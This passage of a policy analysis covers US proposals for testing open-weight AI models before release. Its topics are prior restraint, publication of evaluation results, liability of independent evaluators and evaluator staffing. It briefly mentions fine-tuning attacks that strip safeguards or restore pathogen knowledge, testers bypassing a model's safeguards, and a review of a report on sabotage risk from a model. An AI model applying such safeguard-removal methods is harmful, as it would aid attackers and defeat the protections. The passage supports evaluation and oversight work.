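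If weights are speech, a court would also look closely at the procedure for stopping their release. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court overturned a cinema operator's conviction for showing a film without first submitting it to the state's censors. It held that a censor who wants to stop a film must go to court and prove that the film is unprotected speech, that any restraint before the ruling must be brief, and that the court must decide promptly.

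The Court does not require all of this from every licensing system. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), it held that a city did not have to go to court before refusing a permit for a park event, because the permit rules did not depend on what applicants planned to say. The rules still had to contain clear standards and allow court review. The government would argue that a test for dangerous capabilities also does not depend on the ideas being expressed. That argument may again be more convincing for hacking than for biology.

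The Supreme Court has not decided whether weights are speech, how strictly courts should review limits on publishing them, or whether *Freedman* applies. If *Freedman* does apply, the proposals in Congress would face very different legal risks. Prior approval under the MONITOR Act would be the most vulnerable, especially if officials could postpone a decision indefinitely. Anthropic's leaked draft comes closest to what *Freedman* requires, because the government would have to go to court and prove its case. Critics see that requirement as too protective of developers, but it might help the law survive a court challenge.

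FRONTIER's July text has a weaker position. A court generally could not review a provisional order until the Secretary made it final, which might take 45 days. The developer would then have to sue, and the court could set the order aside only if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. The order would stay in force during the case unless the court suspended it. The U.S. House of Representatives text allows an earlier claim that the emergency-order section violates the Constitution. Lawyers could dispute whether that includes a claim that a particular order violates free speech even though the section is generally valid.

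A hold that followed *Freedman* could still prevent a dangerous release. The law could stop publication for 14 days whenever an evaluator reports an adverse finding. The hold would then end unless the Commerce Department had gone to court, in which case it would continue until the court ruled, for perhaps another 30 days at most. The judge would have to weigh both the harm of publishing the model and the harm of withholding it. In the ten-day example, the hold would start on day 0, so the developer could not respond to a warning by publishing early. The law would also have to make developers wait for the evaluator's result, or a developer that expected to fail could publish before the test was finished.

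## Should the results be published?

An evaluation produces four kinds of information. The verdict is whether the model met the standard for release. The scores are its results on each test. The methods are how the evaluator ran and fine-tuned the model. The attack details are the exact prompts, training examples and altered weights that made it dangerous.

If a model passes, the evaluator should probably publish everything except the attack details by the day the weights come out. A failed model is harder to deal with, because its weights stay private and outsiders can't check the finding.

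| Information | Before release | Once the weights are out | After an adverse finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Publish when final | Correct it if others find errors | Publish, with the type of risk |
| Scores | Publish with the verdict | Add results from later tests | Publish only what explains the decision, because exact scores tell thieves what the weights are worth |
| Methods | Publish the standard procedure, but not the test questions | Publish enough for others to repeat the tests | Give a court or second evaluator the full account |
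| Attack details | Developer and officials only | Withhold | Developer and officials only |

### What changes when anyone has the weights

Security researchers who find a flaw in a program usually tell its maker first and publish after the maker has fixed it. The delay is useful because most users will have installed the fix by the time attackers read about the flaw. OpenAI has a policy of reporting flaws it finds in other organisations' software to the companies or volunteers who maintain it.

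Delaying publication to allow time for a fix achieves much less once a model's weights are public, because the fix won't reach copies people have already downloaded. If an evaluator finds 50 training examples that restore a model's knowledge of pathogens, those examples will keep working on every downloaded copy. The evaluator should keep them private until publishing them would give attackers nothing new. It should also privately warn companies that host the model, since they can still add filters.

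However, withholding some results protects nobody. Many methods for removing safeguards are already public, and a business choosing a model needs to know whether any of them work on it. The evaluator can report that a known method removed the safeguards within an hour without releasing the altered model files.

Publishing the weights also makes it easier to check the evaluator's work. The developer of a closed model can change it, adjust its filters or refuse access to a critic. With open weights, anyone who has enough computing power can run the same tests on the same files. If they find something the evaluator missed, it is too late to recall the model, but the regulator can improve the tests for the next one.

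If an evaluator clears a dangerous model, other researchers may expose the error within weeks, but if it fails a harmless one, the weights are never released, so outsiders can't repeat the test. An evaluator worried about its reputation therefore has a reason to be too strict, and publishing its results strengthens that reason.

### What CAISI and UK AISI publish

The two government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, have already published results for an open-weight model before its weights were due. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, launched Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and planned to release the weights by July 27. The institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on July 23. They found that K3 was well behind the best models at hacking but ahead of GLM-5.2, which had been the strongest open-weight model in June.

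The assessment included scores and an outline of the methods. On ExploitBench, a public set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 never ran its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the most capable models did so on an average of 20 flaws. The institutes also had K3 attack a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best US models.

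The institutes disclosed that K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting these attacks. That might help a criminal choose a model, but the criminal could learn the same thing by asking K3 to write an exploit. Software companies and network defenders got a warning they could act on before the weights came out.

K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, so a 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 0.3% to 45%. If someone with the weights and the simulated network made 100 attempts and ten succeeded, the interval would narrow to about 5% to 18%. That check would take a lot of compute, because the institutes allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt. The institutes called their results preliminary and explained that Moonshot's hosting arrangements had limited which tests they could run. UK AISI planned to test K3 again, on the same basis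 as earlier open-weight models, once the weights were available.

Outside evaluators can also publish results that the developer has not. In its report on GLM-5.2, CAISI gave the model's hacking scores, described the benchmarks in an appendix and noted that Z.ai had published no results of its own on such tests. According to NIST, CAISI has published a similar evaluation of Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 Thinking. It has also published one of DeepSeek V4, which it placed about eight months behind the leading US models (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*).

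All of these models are Chinese, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the K3 results as evidence that the United States still leads in AI. CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models* reports that CAISI's 2025 work on DeepSeek also covered the models' running costs and how often they repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives, neither of which helps decide whether weights are safe to publish. CAISI's record shows that a public institute can release useful scores without releasing instructions for an attack, but it is weaker evidence that the institute would be as open about a dangerous American model.

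### What the July FRONTIER text would make public

Under the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, a very large developer would have 30 days after receiving an IVO's regular assessment to post a summary and a redacted copy on its website. The developer could remove information only as far as reasonably necessary to protect one of the following:

- trade secrets
- cybersecurity
- its methods of preventing risks
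- public safety
- national security
- personal privacy

It would have to describe what kind of information it had removed and why. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and the US Attorney General could demand the full report and its supporting materials.

Thirty days is a long time to wait for a report on open weights, because the weights may be released first. If a developer receives the IVO's report on January 1 and releases the weights on January 11, the public might not see the report until January 31. If an official challenges a redaction that day, the Under Secretary has until March 2 to rule, 50 days after the weights came out. The transparency report due by release day must include the results of the developer's own risk assessments, but it need not include a third party's findings.

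Only the Under Secretary, the Attorney General and state attorneys general who have signed up to receive the reports could request a review of a redaction. A scientist who suspected that a company had hidden a bad score would have to persuade one of them to do so. The bill doesn't specify what happens if the Under Secretary finds a redaction too broad, although a developer that breaks the publication rule could face a fine of up to $1 million a day.

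The scientist also could not get the report through a freedom-of-information request, because the bill exempts assessment reports, summaries and supporting materials that the Under Secretary receives under the IVO rules. The exemption may make companies more willing to hand over sensitive files. But US freedom-of-information law already protects trade secrets and classified information, and it lets requesters ask a judge whether an agency has withheld too much. A blanket exemption removes that check even where disclosure would harm nobody.

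The duty to publish also leaves out some of the most important documents. It covers the IVO's regular assessments, but not the urgent supplementary reports that an IVO must write when an earlier finding no longer holds. The public could go on reading a favourable assessment after the IVO had withdrawn its conclusion. The IVO's opinion on whether the developer's fixes are adequate goes to the Under Secretary, but it doesn't have to be published either.

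Similarly, the Secretary of Commerce would have to publish final emergency orders but not provisional ones, which can last 45 days. Keeping provisional orders unpublished avoids alerting thieves to a dangerous unreleased model. It also makes unfair treatment harder to spot, though congressional committees would receive a copy of every order within three days.

Even with these gaps, FRONTIER would be much more open than the federal framework of August 2026, whose rules are unpublished. Commerce Department officials would have to propose FRONTIER's regulations publicly and take comments before adopting them. The Center for American Progress warns that under secret rules an administration could demand changes to a model's outputs as a condition of release, or favour a company in which the president's family had invested, though it does not claim that either has happened. Several senators have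 written to the administration for information about the framework.

### METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic

The public can check little when it sees only conclusions, as a recent case involving a closed company shows. From August to October 2026, Anthropic gave METR internal data and interviews so that METR could estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster.

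*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though a rate of 1.3 or three times the earlier pace would not have surprised them. Readers could examine the benchmark analysis, which produced estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the assumptions, but not much of the other evidence that led the team towards two. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive.

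METR's access still told the public something it would not otherwise have learned. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up below a factor of two, but Brinsa recounts that in the private version the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models then in use posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

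METR could also disclose that Anthropic had used its right to redact, and say whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material. It described the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. FRONTIER requires a developer to explain its redactions but not to state whether the conclusions depend on them. Adding that requirement would help readers tell whether a redaction removed a minor detail, such as a staff name, or evidence that supports the conclusions.

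Redactions are often much less damaging. Lucas Sato of METR listed what was redacted from its GPT-5 report, including longer extracts from the model's written reasoning, and said none of it affected the conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions.

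Anthropic's reason for secrecy would also be weaker for an open-weight model's scores, because a rival could download the model and measure them. Developers may still have a good reason not to describe what they filtered out of the training data, since an attacker could learn from the description which material to put back.

### Time to fix problems before publication

OpenAI has asked for time to fix problems before assessors publish. That time needs a limit, or a company could release the weights before the public had seen the report. A rule could give the developer 14 days to respond and require the evaluator to publish when the 14 days end or the weights are released, whichever comes first. If the developer fixes the model, the evaluator could publish the verdict on the new version and disclose that an earlier version failed, but leave out any attack that still works.

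Voluntary arrangements give companies more control. In a 2025 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked AI companies which publication terms applied to their outside evaluators. The options included publishing freely after release, publishing after the company had reviewed and possibly redacted the findings, and having the company reproduce an independent report without redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) sets out disclosure periods and a dispute process for assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Safety researchers told NPR, in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), that the programme fell far short of what the company had promised.

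METR's *Updates* lists a summary of its recommendations for the tests of gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, and what OpenAI did about them. The summary is dated October 23, 2025, 11 weeks after OpenAI released the weights. Until then, anyone deciding how far to trust the tests had to rely mainly on OpenAI's account of the outside advice.

### Would tiered disclosure satisfy both sides?

Tiered disclosure gives different readers different versions of the same evaluation. Everyone would see the verdict, the main scores and their uncertainty, the limits on the evaluator's access, and a hash identifying the tested files. Approved researchers would also see the test questions and enough about the fine-tuning to criticise it. Only the developer, officials and evaluators with a specific need would see working attacks or classified material.

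Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that some safety information could help malicious people or reveal commercial secrets, so evaluators should see it and publish their evidence and reasoned conclusions. METR (2026) had already done this in March, when it read Anthropic's full report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and assessed both the report and the redactions in the public version. This arrangement depends on evaluators being free to disagree with the developer. FRONTIER should therefore add an express right for IVOs to publish their own account if they think a developer's summary is misleading.

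That freedom would also help evaluators resist pressure. A developer has more reason to lobby over a verdict that customers and investors will read, and an evaluator that expects public criticism may obscure a clear finding with caveats. But secrecy makes it easier for a developer or an official to suppress the finding. Fixed publication dates and a ban on changing conclusions at the developer's request would reduce both risks.

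For a model that passes, tiered disclosure addresses most of the concerns on each side. Attackers get no instructions from the evaluator, while independent researchers can download the model and run their own tests without joining an approved list. The restricted material would still need protection. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

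If a model failed, the public would have to trust people who had seen the evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepted METR's redactions as necessary to get the assessment at all, but urged Congress to obtain the full version. A mandate could provide a similar check by giving the sealed report to the judge who reviews the hold and to a second evaluator chosen by the regulator. The regulator could also review the sealed material each year and publish any parts that newer public models had made harmless to disclose. If a comparable model was available by then, researchers could use it to check whether the evaluator's fears had been reasonable.

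## Who is liable if a cleared model causes harm?

Suppose an IVO clears an open-weight model, and a stranger retrains it and uses it in an attack that kills 200 people. The attacker is liable but probably has no money. The victims' families could sue the developer and might also sue the IVO for missing the danger. FRONTIER's July text would block nearly every claim against the IVO. Without that protection, the families would have a case against the IVO in principle but would struggle to prove it.

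Near-total immunity for private evaluators is probably a mistake. They should be liable for careless work up to a fixed sum, and the law should require them to carry insurance for that amount. The limit should not apply to an evaluator that falsifies a result.

### What the July FRONTIER text protects

The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives makes an IVO immune from suit, under federal and state law, for any loss that results when a catastrophic risk of a model it assessed becomes real. The only condition is that the IVO held a licence at the time. The idea goes back at least to the June draft, which Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* described as giving IVOs a "liability shield".

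The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct. The bill takes its definition of wilful misconduct from a 2005 law that protects the makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. Under that definition, the IVO must have acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, knowingly without justification, and in disregard of an obvious risk that would very probably outweigh any benefit. Recklessness is not enough, so an IVO that skipped the fine-tuning tests to save money would probably not be liable.

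The procedure also favours the IVO. Victims would need clear and convincing evidence, whereas an ordinary civil claim need only be more likely true than not. They would lose automatically if the IVO had followed its obligations under the bill and the Commerce Department's rules and recommendations. They could not demand the IVO's documents until the court had ruled on any motion to dismiss, so they would have to describe what the IVO knew and intended before seeing its files.

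A bank that lost $2 billion could not sue even an IVO that had invented its results, because the exception doesn't cover property. The 2005 law set up a fund to compensate people injured by the products it protects. FRONTIER's section on IVOs copies that law's definition but doesn't set up a fund.

The immunity has some odd limits:

- It covers only catastrophic risks, so victims might be able to sue an IVO over an attack that injured 40 people but not over one that injured 400.
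- It covers only frontier models, so an IVO that tested gpt-oss-120b would have no protection.
- It names IVOs but not their subcontractors. A specialist biology laboratory would take on the IVO's duties for its part of the work, and would have to argue that it also shared the immunity.
- It does not cover claims over a harmless model that an IVO wrongly failed, since no catastrophe has happened. The developer could try to sue for its lost sales.

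The last of these gives an IVO a financial reason to be lenient, because it could never owe damages for wrongly clearing a model that then caused a catastrophe, but it might owe them for wrongly failing one. IVOs could insist on contracts that rule out claims over wrongly failed models, but a developer choosing among competing IVOs might refuse to sign one. A mandate should protect IVOs from liability for adverse findings they make honestly and with reasonable care.

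The bill's section on IVOs sets fines for developers that break its rules, but none for IVOs. An IVO can lose its licence, and Fathom presents this as how government would hold verifiers to account. But losing a licence does not compensate victims, and the threat of it does little to deter a firm that is about to close. An IVO that knowingly lied to the Commerce Department could also be prosecuted under the existing federal law against false statements.

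It is unclear whether the newer proposals keep the immunity. The sponsors of the revised FRONTIER Act and of MONITOR both have to decide this, but the comparison by Hashim and colleagues does not mention evaluator immunity. The SAFE draft uses government evaluators, who have a different kind of protection, and makes developers liable for some harms. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports another House draft that would make it easier to sue developers. Victims would still need a developer with enough money to pay and assets that an American court can reach, which many publishers of open weights may not have.

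### What would happen without immunity

Without a special rule, victims would sue the evaluator for negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care. They would first have to show that the evaluator owed them a duty of care, since its contract was with the developer or the regulator.

Section 324A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, covers people who take on work that protects others. Someone who does such work carelessly can be liable for physical harm to a third party if the carelessness increased the risk, if the client owed the third party a duty to do the work, or if somebody relied on the work.

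Someone harmed by a cleared model could argue that the evaluator increased the danger, that it took on a duty the developer owed them, or that the developer relied on its clearance. Many courts read the first ground narrowly because an inspector who overlooks a danger hasn't usually increased it. The second depends on whether a developer owes a duty to strangers harmed by someone else's misuse of its model, which courts have not settled. Reliance is the victims' best argument. If the law forbids release without clearance, the developer plainly relied on the clearance when it published the model. The argument is weaker if the developer may publish regardless of what the evaluator finds.

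Section 324A doesn't cover purely financial losses, which courts treat more cautiously. The classic case is *Ultramares v. Touche*, which New York's highest court decided in 1931. The accounting firm Touche, Niven & Company had certified a rubber importer's accounts and supplied 32 signed copies, knowing the importer would show them to lenders. The accounts showed a net worth of over $1 million, but the importer was insolvent. Ultramares, which had lent the importer money, sued the accountants.

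The court rejected the negligence claim, and Judge Benjamin Cardozo warned of "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". That description fits open weights well, since anyone can download them, use them for years and harm people the evaluator has never heard of. The court did let Ultramares pursue a fraud claim, and suggested that very careless work could be evidence that the accountants did not honestly believe their certificate. Many states have since relaxed the rule on negligence.

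Product testing is closer to what an AI evaluator does. In *Hempstead v. General Fire Extinguisher Corp.* (1967), someone injured by an exploding fire extinguisher sued Underwriters Laboratories, which had tested and approved the design. A federal court in Delaware applied section 324A and refused to dismiss the claim before trial. The court did not decide whether the laboratory had been careless, but its ruling suggests that a private laboratory can owe a duty to people who never hired it, at least when the harm is physical. The comparison is imperfect because someone who misuses an open-weight model may have rebuilt part of it, while an extinguisher's owner uses it roughly as its designers intended.

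### The PIP breast-implant case

The closest example of victims suing a certifier comes from Europe. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. Hundreds of thousands of women worldwide received its implants. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, and PIP went bankrupt, so many women sued TÜV Rheinland, the German company that had certified PIP's quality system under EU rules.

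TÜV had visited PIP eight times in about ten years, always with notice, so PIP's staff could hide the industrial gel beforehand. TÜV did not test the implants or examine PIP's business records.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV for €40,000. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's Court of Justice what the rules required of a certifier. In February 2017, the EU court ruled that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, but that a certifier with evidence of a possible defect had to take every step needed to do its job. It left the question of when patients could claim damages to national law. In June, the German court dismissed Schmitt's claim because nothing showed that TÜV had evidence of a possible defect.

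A French commercial court in Toulon held TÜV liable in 2013, an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed that decision in 2015, and France's highest civil court, the Court of Cassation, overturned the reversal in 2018. In 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found that TÜV had been negligent, and the Court of Cassation upheld TÜV's liability in 2023. An important part of the argument concerned purchasing records, which showed that PIP had bought too little approved gel for the number of implants it made.

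The rulings differ partly because judges disagreed about how much a certifier should have noticed. An AI evaluator could face the same dispute if a model scored suspiciously badly on virology questions but well on the rest of biology. The evaluator could argue that nobody had told it to investigate further, unless the law required it to fine-tune every model. A mandate that specifies the tests would give victims a clearer standard and protect evaluators that met it.

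The case also shows how slowly courts settle liability. The French courts took until 2023 to decide whether TÜV was responsible for a fraud that inspectors had exposed 13 years earlier. A laboratory that cleared a dangerous model might close long before a court ruled on its liability.

### Why government evaluators are hard to sue

Under sovereign immunity, nobody can sue the US government without its consent. Congress gave that consent for many negligence claims in the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, but it excluded claims over a "discretionary function", a decision in which officials had to weigh policy. If CAISI cleared a dangerous model, this exclusion would be the victims' main obstacle to suing the government.

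*United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984) shows how far the federal government's immunity from lawsuits can extend. After a Boeing 707 caught fire in the air, the victims' families and the airline blamed federal officials who had certified that type of aircraft. The officials had relied on the manufacturer to comply with the safety rules and only spot-checked its work. The Supreme Court barred the claims because it considered the choice of spot checks a policy decision about how to use limited staff.

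In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), by contrast, the Supreme Court unanimously allowed a suit against the federal government to continue. Kevan Berkovitz, a baby, caught polio from an oral vaccine. His family alleged that one federal agency had licensed the vaccine without first receiving required test data, and that another had approved the release of a batch that failed safety standards. The Court reasoned that officials have no discretion to ignore a rule that specifies exactly what they must do.

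The wording of a testing mandate would therefore affect whether victims could sue. If regulations required CAISI to spend $1 million on fine-tuning and its staff cleared a model without spending that much, the case would resemble *Berkovitz*. If the regulations told staff to use whatever effort seemed reasonable, it would be more like *Varig*. A judgement that a model's benefits outweighed its risks would almost certainly be discretionary.

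The Act also bars claims based on misrepresentation, including careless misstatements, which could defeat a lawsuit by a company that lost money by trusting an official clearance. It excludes harm suffered abroad, although people all over the world can download the weights. Victims can't avoid these limits by suing individual staff, because federal law generally makes the government the defendant instead.

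Government evaluators don't depend on developers' fees, so the threat of a lawsuit is less necessary to discourage leniency. But their immunity leaves victims without compensation if the developer can't pay. Congress could create a fund for those victims without letting courts review every clearance.

### Proving that the clearance caused the harm

Even with no immunity, victims of a retrained model would have to prove a long chain of facts:

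1. The attacker used this model, and not one of the many others available.
2. The model's help made the attack possible or more harmful.
3. A reasonably careful evaluator would have found the danger with the methods known at the time.
4. An adverse finding would have kept the weights from the public.
5. The attacker's own crime does not relieve the evaluator of responsibility.

Proving that the attacker used the cleared model is hard because the attacker ran it privately and may have deleted the altered copy. Proving that the harm would not have happened without that model gets harder as more models become available. If an equally capable model was already public, the evaluator could argue that the attacker would have used that one instead.

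If a stranger modifies a cleared model and it causes harm, the evaluator's liability depends on what the stranger did. If the stranger removed the model's refusals for a few dollars, a competent evaluator should have discovered that this was possible. If the stranger spent months teaching the model secret data, or used a technique invented two years after the test, the evaluator may have done nothing wrong. If the rule described the attacker that evaluators must assume, a court could ask whether the real attack fell within that attacker's budget, data and tools.

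The fourth requires the court to consider what would have happened if the finding had been different. Under an advisory scheme, the developer might have released the model anyway.

The fifth is easier for victims than it sounds. Courts sometimes treat a stranger's crime as breaking the link between careless conduct and harm. But under section 449 of the same *Restatement*, a crime doesn't excuse someone who carelessly failed to guard against it. Fine-tuning tests are meant to guard against hostile retraining.

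Under the July text, IVOs must keep their materials for five years. People may still be using a model after that, so evidence may disappear before anyone sues. A regulator could keep a sealed record of the test methods and results for longer.

### A testing fee against a billion-dollar loss

An example with invented figures shows why evaluators fear liability. A laboratory charges $2 million to test a model and spends $1.5 million on the work, so it makes $500,000. Each test carries a 1-in-1,000 chance that the laboratory carelessly clears a model that then causes a $1 billion loss. If the laboratory had to pay for that loss, a single claim would take the profit from 2,000 tests, and its expected liability would be $1 million per test, twice its profit.

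Suppose an extra fine-tuning run costs $200,000 and halves the chance of a careless clearance. It prevents $500,000 of harm on average, so it is worth doing. Whether the laboratory saves money by doing it depends on how much the laboratory stands to lose. The insured rows in the table are based on an insurer that can see how careful the laboratory is and adjusts the premium to match.

| Laboratory's position | Most it can lose | Expected liability with the standard test | Liability avoided by the extra run | Does the $200,000 run pay? |
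|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immune | $0 | $0 | $0 | No |
| No cap, no insurance, $20 million in assets | $20 million | $20,000 | $10,000 | No |
| $50 million cap, insured | $50 million | $50,000 | $25,000 | No |
| $500 million cap, insured | $500 million | $500,000 | $250,000 | Yes |
| No cap, insured for the full loss | $1 billion | $1 million | $500,000 | Yes |

Unlimited liability does little to make a small, uninsured laboratory careful, because the laboratory can't lose more than it owns. In this example, the liability cap has to exceed $400 million before the extra run pays for itself. If victims could prove only half of the claims they deserved to win, the cap would have to exceed $800 million.

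### The case for and against immunity

Supporters of immunity can argue that a non-profit such as METR could lose everything in one lawsuit and has no fees to offset that risk. Specialists in biology might refuse the most important work. Fear of lawsuits could also make evaluators fail harmless models or fill their reports with so many caveats that nobody could use them. The developer is arguably a fairer target for a lawsuit, because it chose to build and publish the model and usually stands to gain far more from it.

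The argument is less convincing for the largest developers. In the example, raising the fee from $2 million to $3 million would cover the whole expected liability, and that is a small amount compared with the cost of training a leading model. These companies could afford the higher fee, if someone would sell the insurance. A university that publishes a small model probably could not, though its model would usually carry less risk and need a cheaper test.

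The case for liability is that a laboratory with immunity saves money by working carelessly while other people suffer the harm. The factory auditors in Gujarat reported false readings when accuracy brought them no reward. Lawsuits also uncover internal documents that could show a laboratory ignored a warning or ran a weaker test than it reported. Such disclosure matters more when most of an evaluator's work is confidential.

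If the regulator requires the extra fine-tuning run and repeats a random sample of tests, a laboratory has a reason to do good work even if nobody can sue it. But these rules can't compensate victims, and a regulator that has approved a laboratory's methods may be reluctant to admit that they were poor. Modest liability could therefore supplement these rules.

### Would a cap and compulsory insurance work?

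Other fields already have liability caps and insurance requirements. In Germany, an auditor of a listed company owes that company at most €16 million for ordinary negligence. Germany removed the cap for gross negligence after the payments firm Wirecard collapsed. A 2002 US law limits claims against sellers of approved anti-terrorism technology to the amount of insurance the government requires them to carry. EU medical-device rules generally require certifiers like TÜV to have liability insurance.

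A cap on AI evaluators' liability would make the worst case small enough to insure, and compulsory insurance would provide money for claims even if the laboratory had closed. The insurance would need to cover claims made years after the test. Insurers would also have a reason to check a laboratory's methods. Fire insurers did something similar in the 1890s, when they backed the founding of Underwriters Laboratories to have electrical equipment tested.

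Insurers may not want to cover testing laboratories. They have no history of AI catastrophes to base premiums on, and one flaw in a widely used test could lead to claims against several laboratories at once. If private insurance is unavailable, making it compulsory would shut down testing as surely as unlimited liability would. The government might have to provide the cover itself for the first few years.

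A cap also leaves most of a billion-dollar loss unpaid. One way to cover the rest is a shared pool like the US nuclear industry's. Under the Price-Anderson Act, each large reactor's operator must buy $500 million of private insurance, and all the operators contribute to the pool if an accident costs more than that, for a total of about $16 billion. AI developers could contribute to a similar pool in proportion to their revenue. The pool would have to cover harm from open-weight models whose developers couldn't pay, and larger companies would object to paying for their rivals' mistakes.

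A workable rule might make a private evaluator liable for negligence up to $50 million per model, with compulsory insurance for that amount and no cap for deliberate falsification. By the figures above, that would add about $50,000 to the cost of a test, before the insurer's own costs and profit. The rule would not persuade a laboratory to pay for the extra fine-tuning run, so the regulator would still have to require the run. The cap should apply to smaller accidents as well as catastrophes, and to subcontractors as well as the IVO. An evaluator that properly carried out every required test should have a strong defence, unless it ignored clear signs that those tests had missed something.

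## Can evaluators keep up with the pace of releases?

Developers publish about two or three major open-weight models a month. Four teams totaling about 50 staff could test 24 models a year for six weeks each. That would cost more than Congress now gives CAISI for all its work, but little compared with what developers spend on training. Clusters of releases are a harder problem, because some developers could wait two months for a test to begin even if evaluators had enough staff for the yearly total.

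### How many models would need testing?

Evaluators' workload depends mainly on which models the law covers. By June 2026, yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* had tracked 324 open models, of which only 23 beat every earlier open model on a general index of ability. A law that covered all 324 would create about 14 times as much work as one that covered only those 23.

An automatically compiled timeline from Keenable lists 20 major open-weight releases in 2026 up to August, or about 30 a year. A particular law might not cover all of them, so 24 a year is a reasonable planning figure. At the end of 2025, Understanding AI profiled 13 of the most significant developers. The strongest were mostly Chinese, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, so evaluators' workload in any one country also depends on whether its law covers foreign companies.

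FRONTIER's threshold might apply to as few of these models as it does to earlier ones. Z.ai's GLM-5 uses 44 billion parameters per token, by Keenable's figures, so it would have to be trained on about 380 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, more than ten times what Alibaba used for Qwen3. The July text also counts computing used for later fine-tuning, but that would have to be enormous to make up the difference. The EU's threshold is a tenth as high, so a model like GLM-5 would reach it with about 38 trillion tokens.

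Releases also bunch together. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) lists ten releases between January 27 and February 17. On two days in that period, two developers released models on the same day. Future AGI (2026) counted nine models whose weights became available in July.

### Who could test them now?

CAISI, now renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), still has a small budget. Congress gave it $10 million of the $55 million set aside for AI work at NIST, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, includes part of a temporary loan and puts the center's resources at about $15 million for the 2026 financial year.

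Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that many people in Washington rate CAISI's technical staff among the best in the city. But in October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. In November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reported that the centre had lost staff and had no permanent director.

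The Associated Press puts UK AISI's annual budget at about eight times CAISI's. Britain's technology department, DSIT, says the institute has more than 100 technical staff and has tested over 30 advanced models. That is roughly 13 models a year since the institute opened in November 2023, about half the load assumed here. Hiring more staff will be difficult because pay for most employees is capped at £145,000, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), and many turned down multimillion-dollar pay packages to work there.

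The EU's AI Office employs more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the office's two enforcement units expect about 40 more posts in 2027. Much of the staff's work is supervising companies, so only some of them could run tests. The think tank Pour Demain has recommended having at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

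Private capacity is harder to measure because no government has yet licensed an IVO. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that a pool of third parties qualified to audit frontier AI "does not meaningfully exist today" and would take years to build. It also worries that if Congress overrode state laws before assessors were available, the old rules would disappear before the new ones worked.

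The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives would at least reveal any shortage of IVOs. The audit office would have to report on the IVO market every year, with the first report due within a year of the bill's passage. Each report would also have to identify barriers to new IVOs and recommend changes. But the one-year countdown for every company that had to hire an IVO would start when the first one was licensed, even if that IVO could take only one client.

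### How long does a test take?

Published tests have been quick. UK AISI released its findings on Anthropic's Mythos six days after the company announced it, and its testers needed about six hours to get past the safeguards on a new version of ChatGPT. UK AISI and CAISI published their first results on Kimi K3 a week after its launch. The first two models were closed and K3's weights were not yet out, so these tests give little evidence of how long it takes to retrain an open-weight model and test it again.

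Training may take less time than the rest of the evaluation. O'Brien and colleagues' longest attack on their filtered models ran for about 17 hours, though those models were small. An evaluator also has to install the model, remove its refusals, collect training material and check the results. Six weeks would allow one week for setup, two for fine-tuning, two for testing and one for checking and writing. This schedule is an assumption, and a first attempt at a new kind of model could easily take longer.

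### How many teams would that take?

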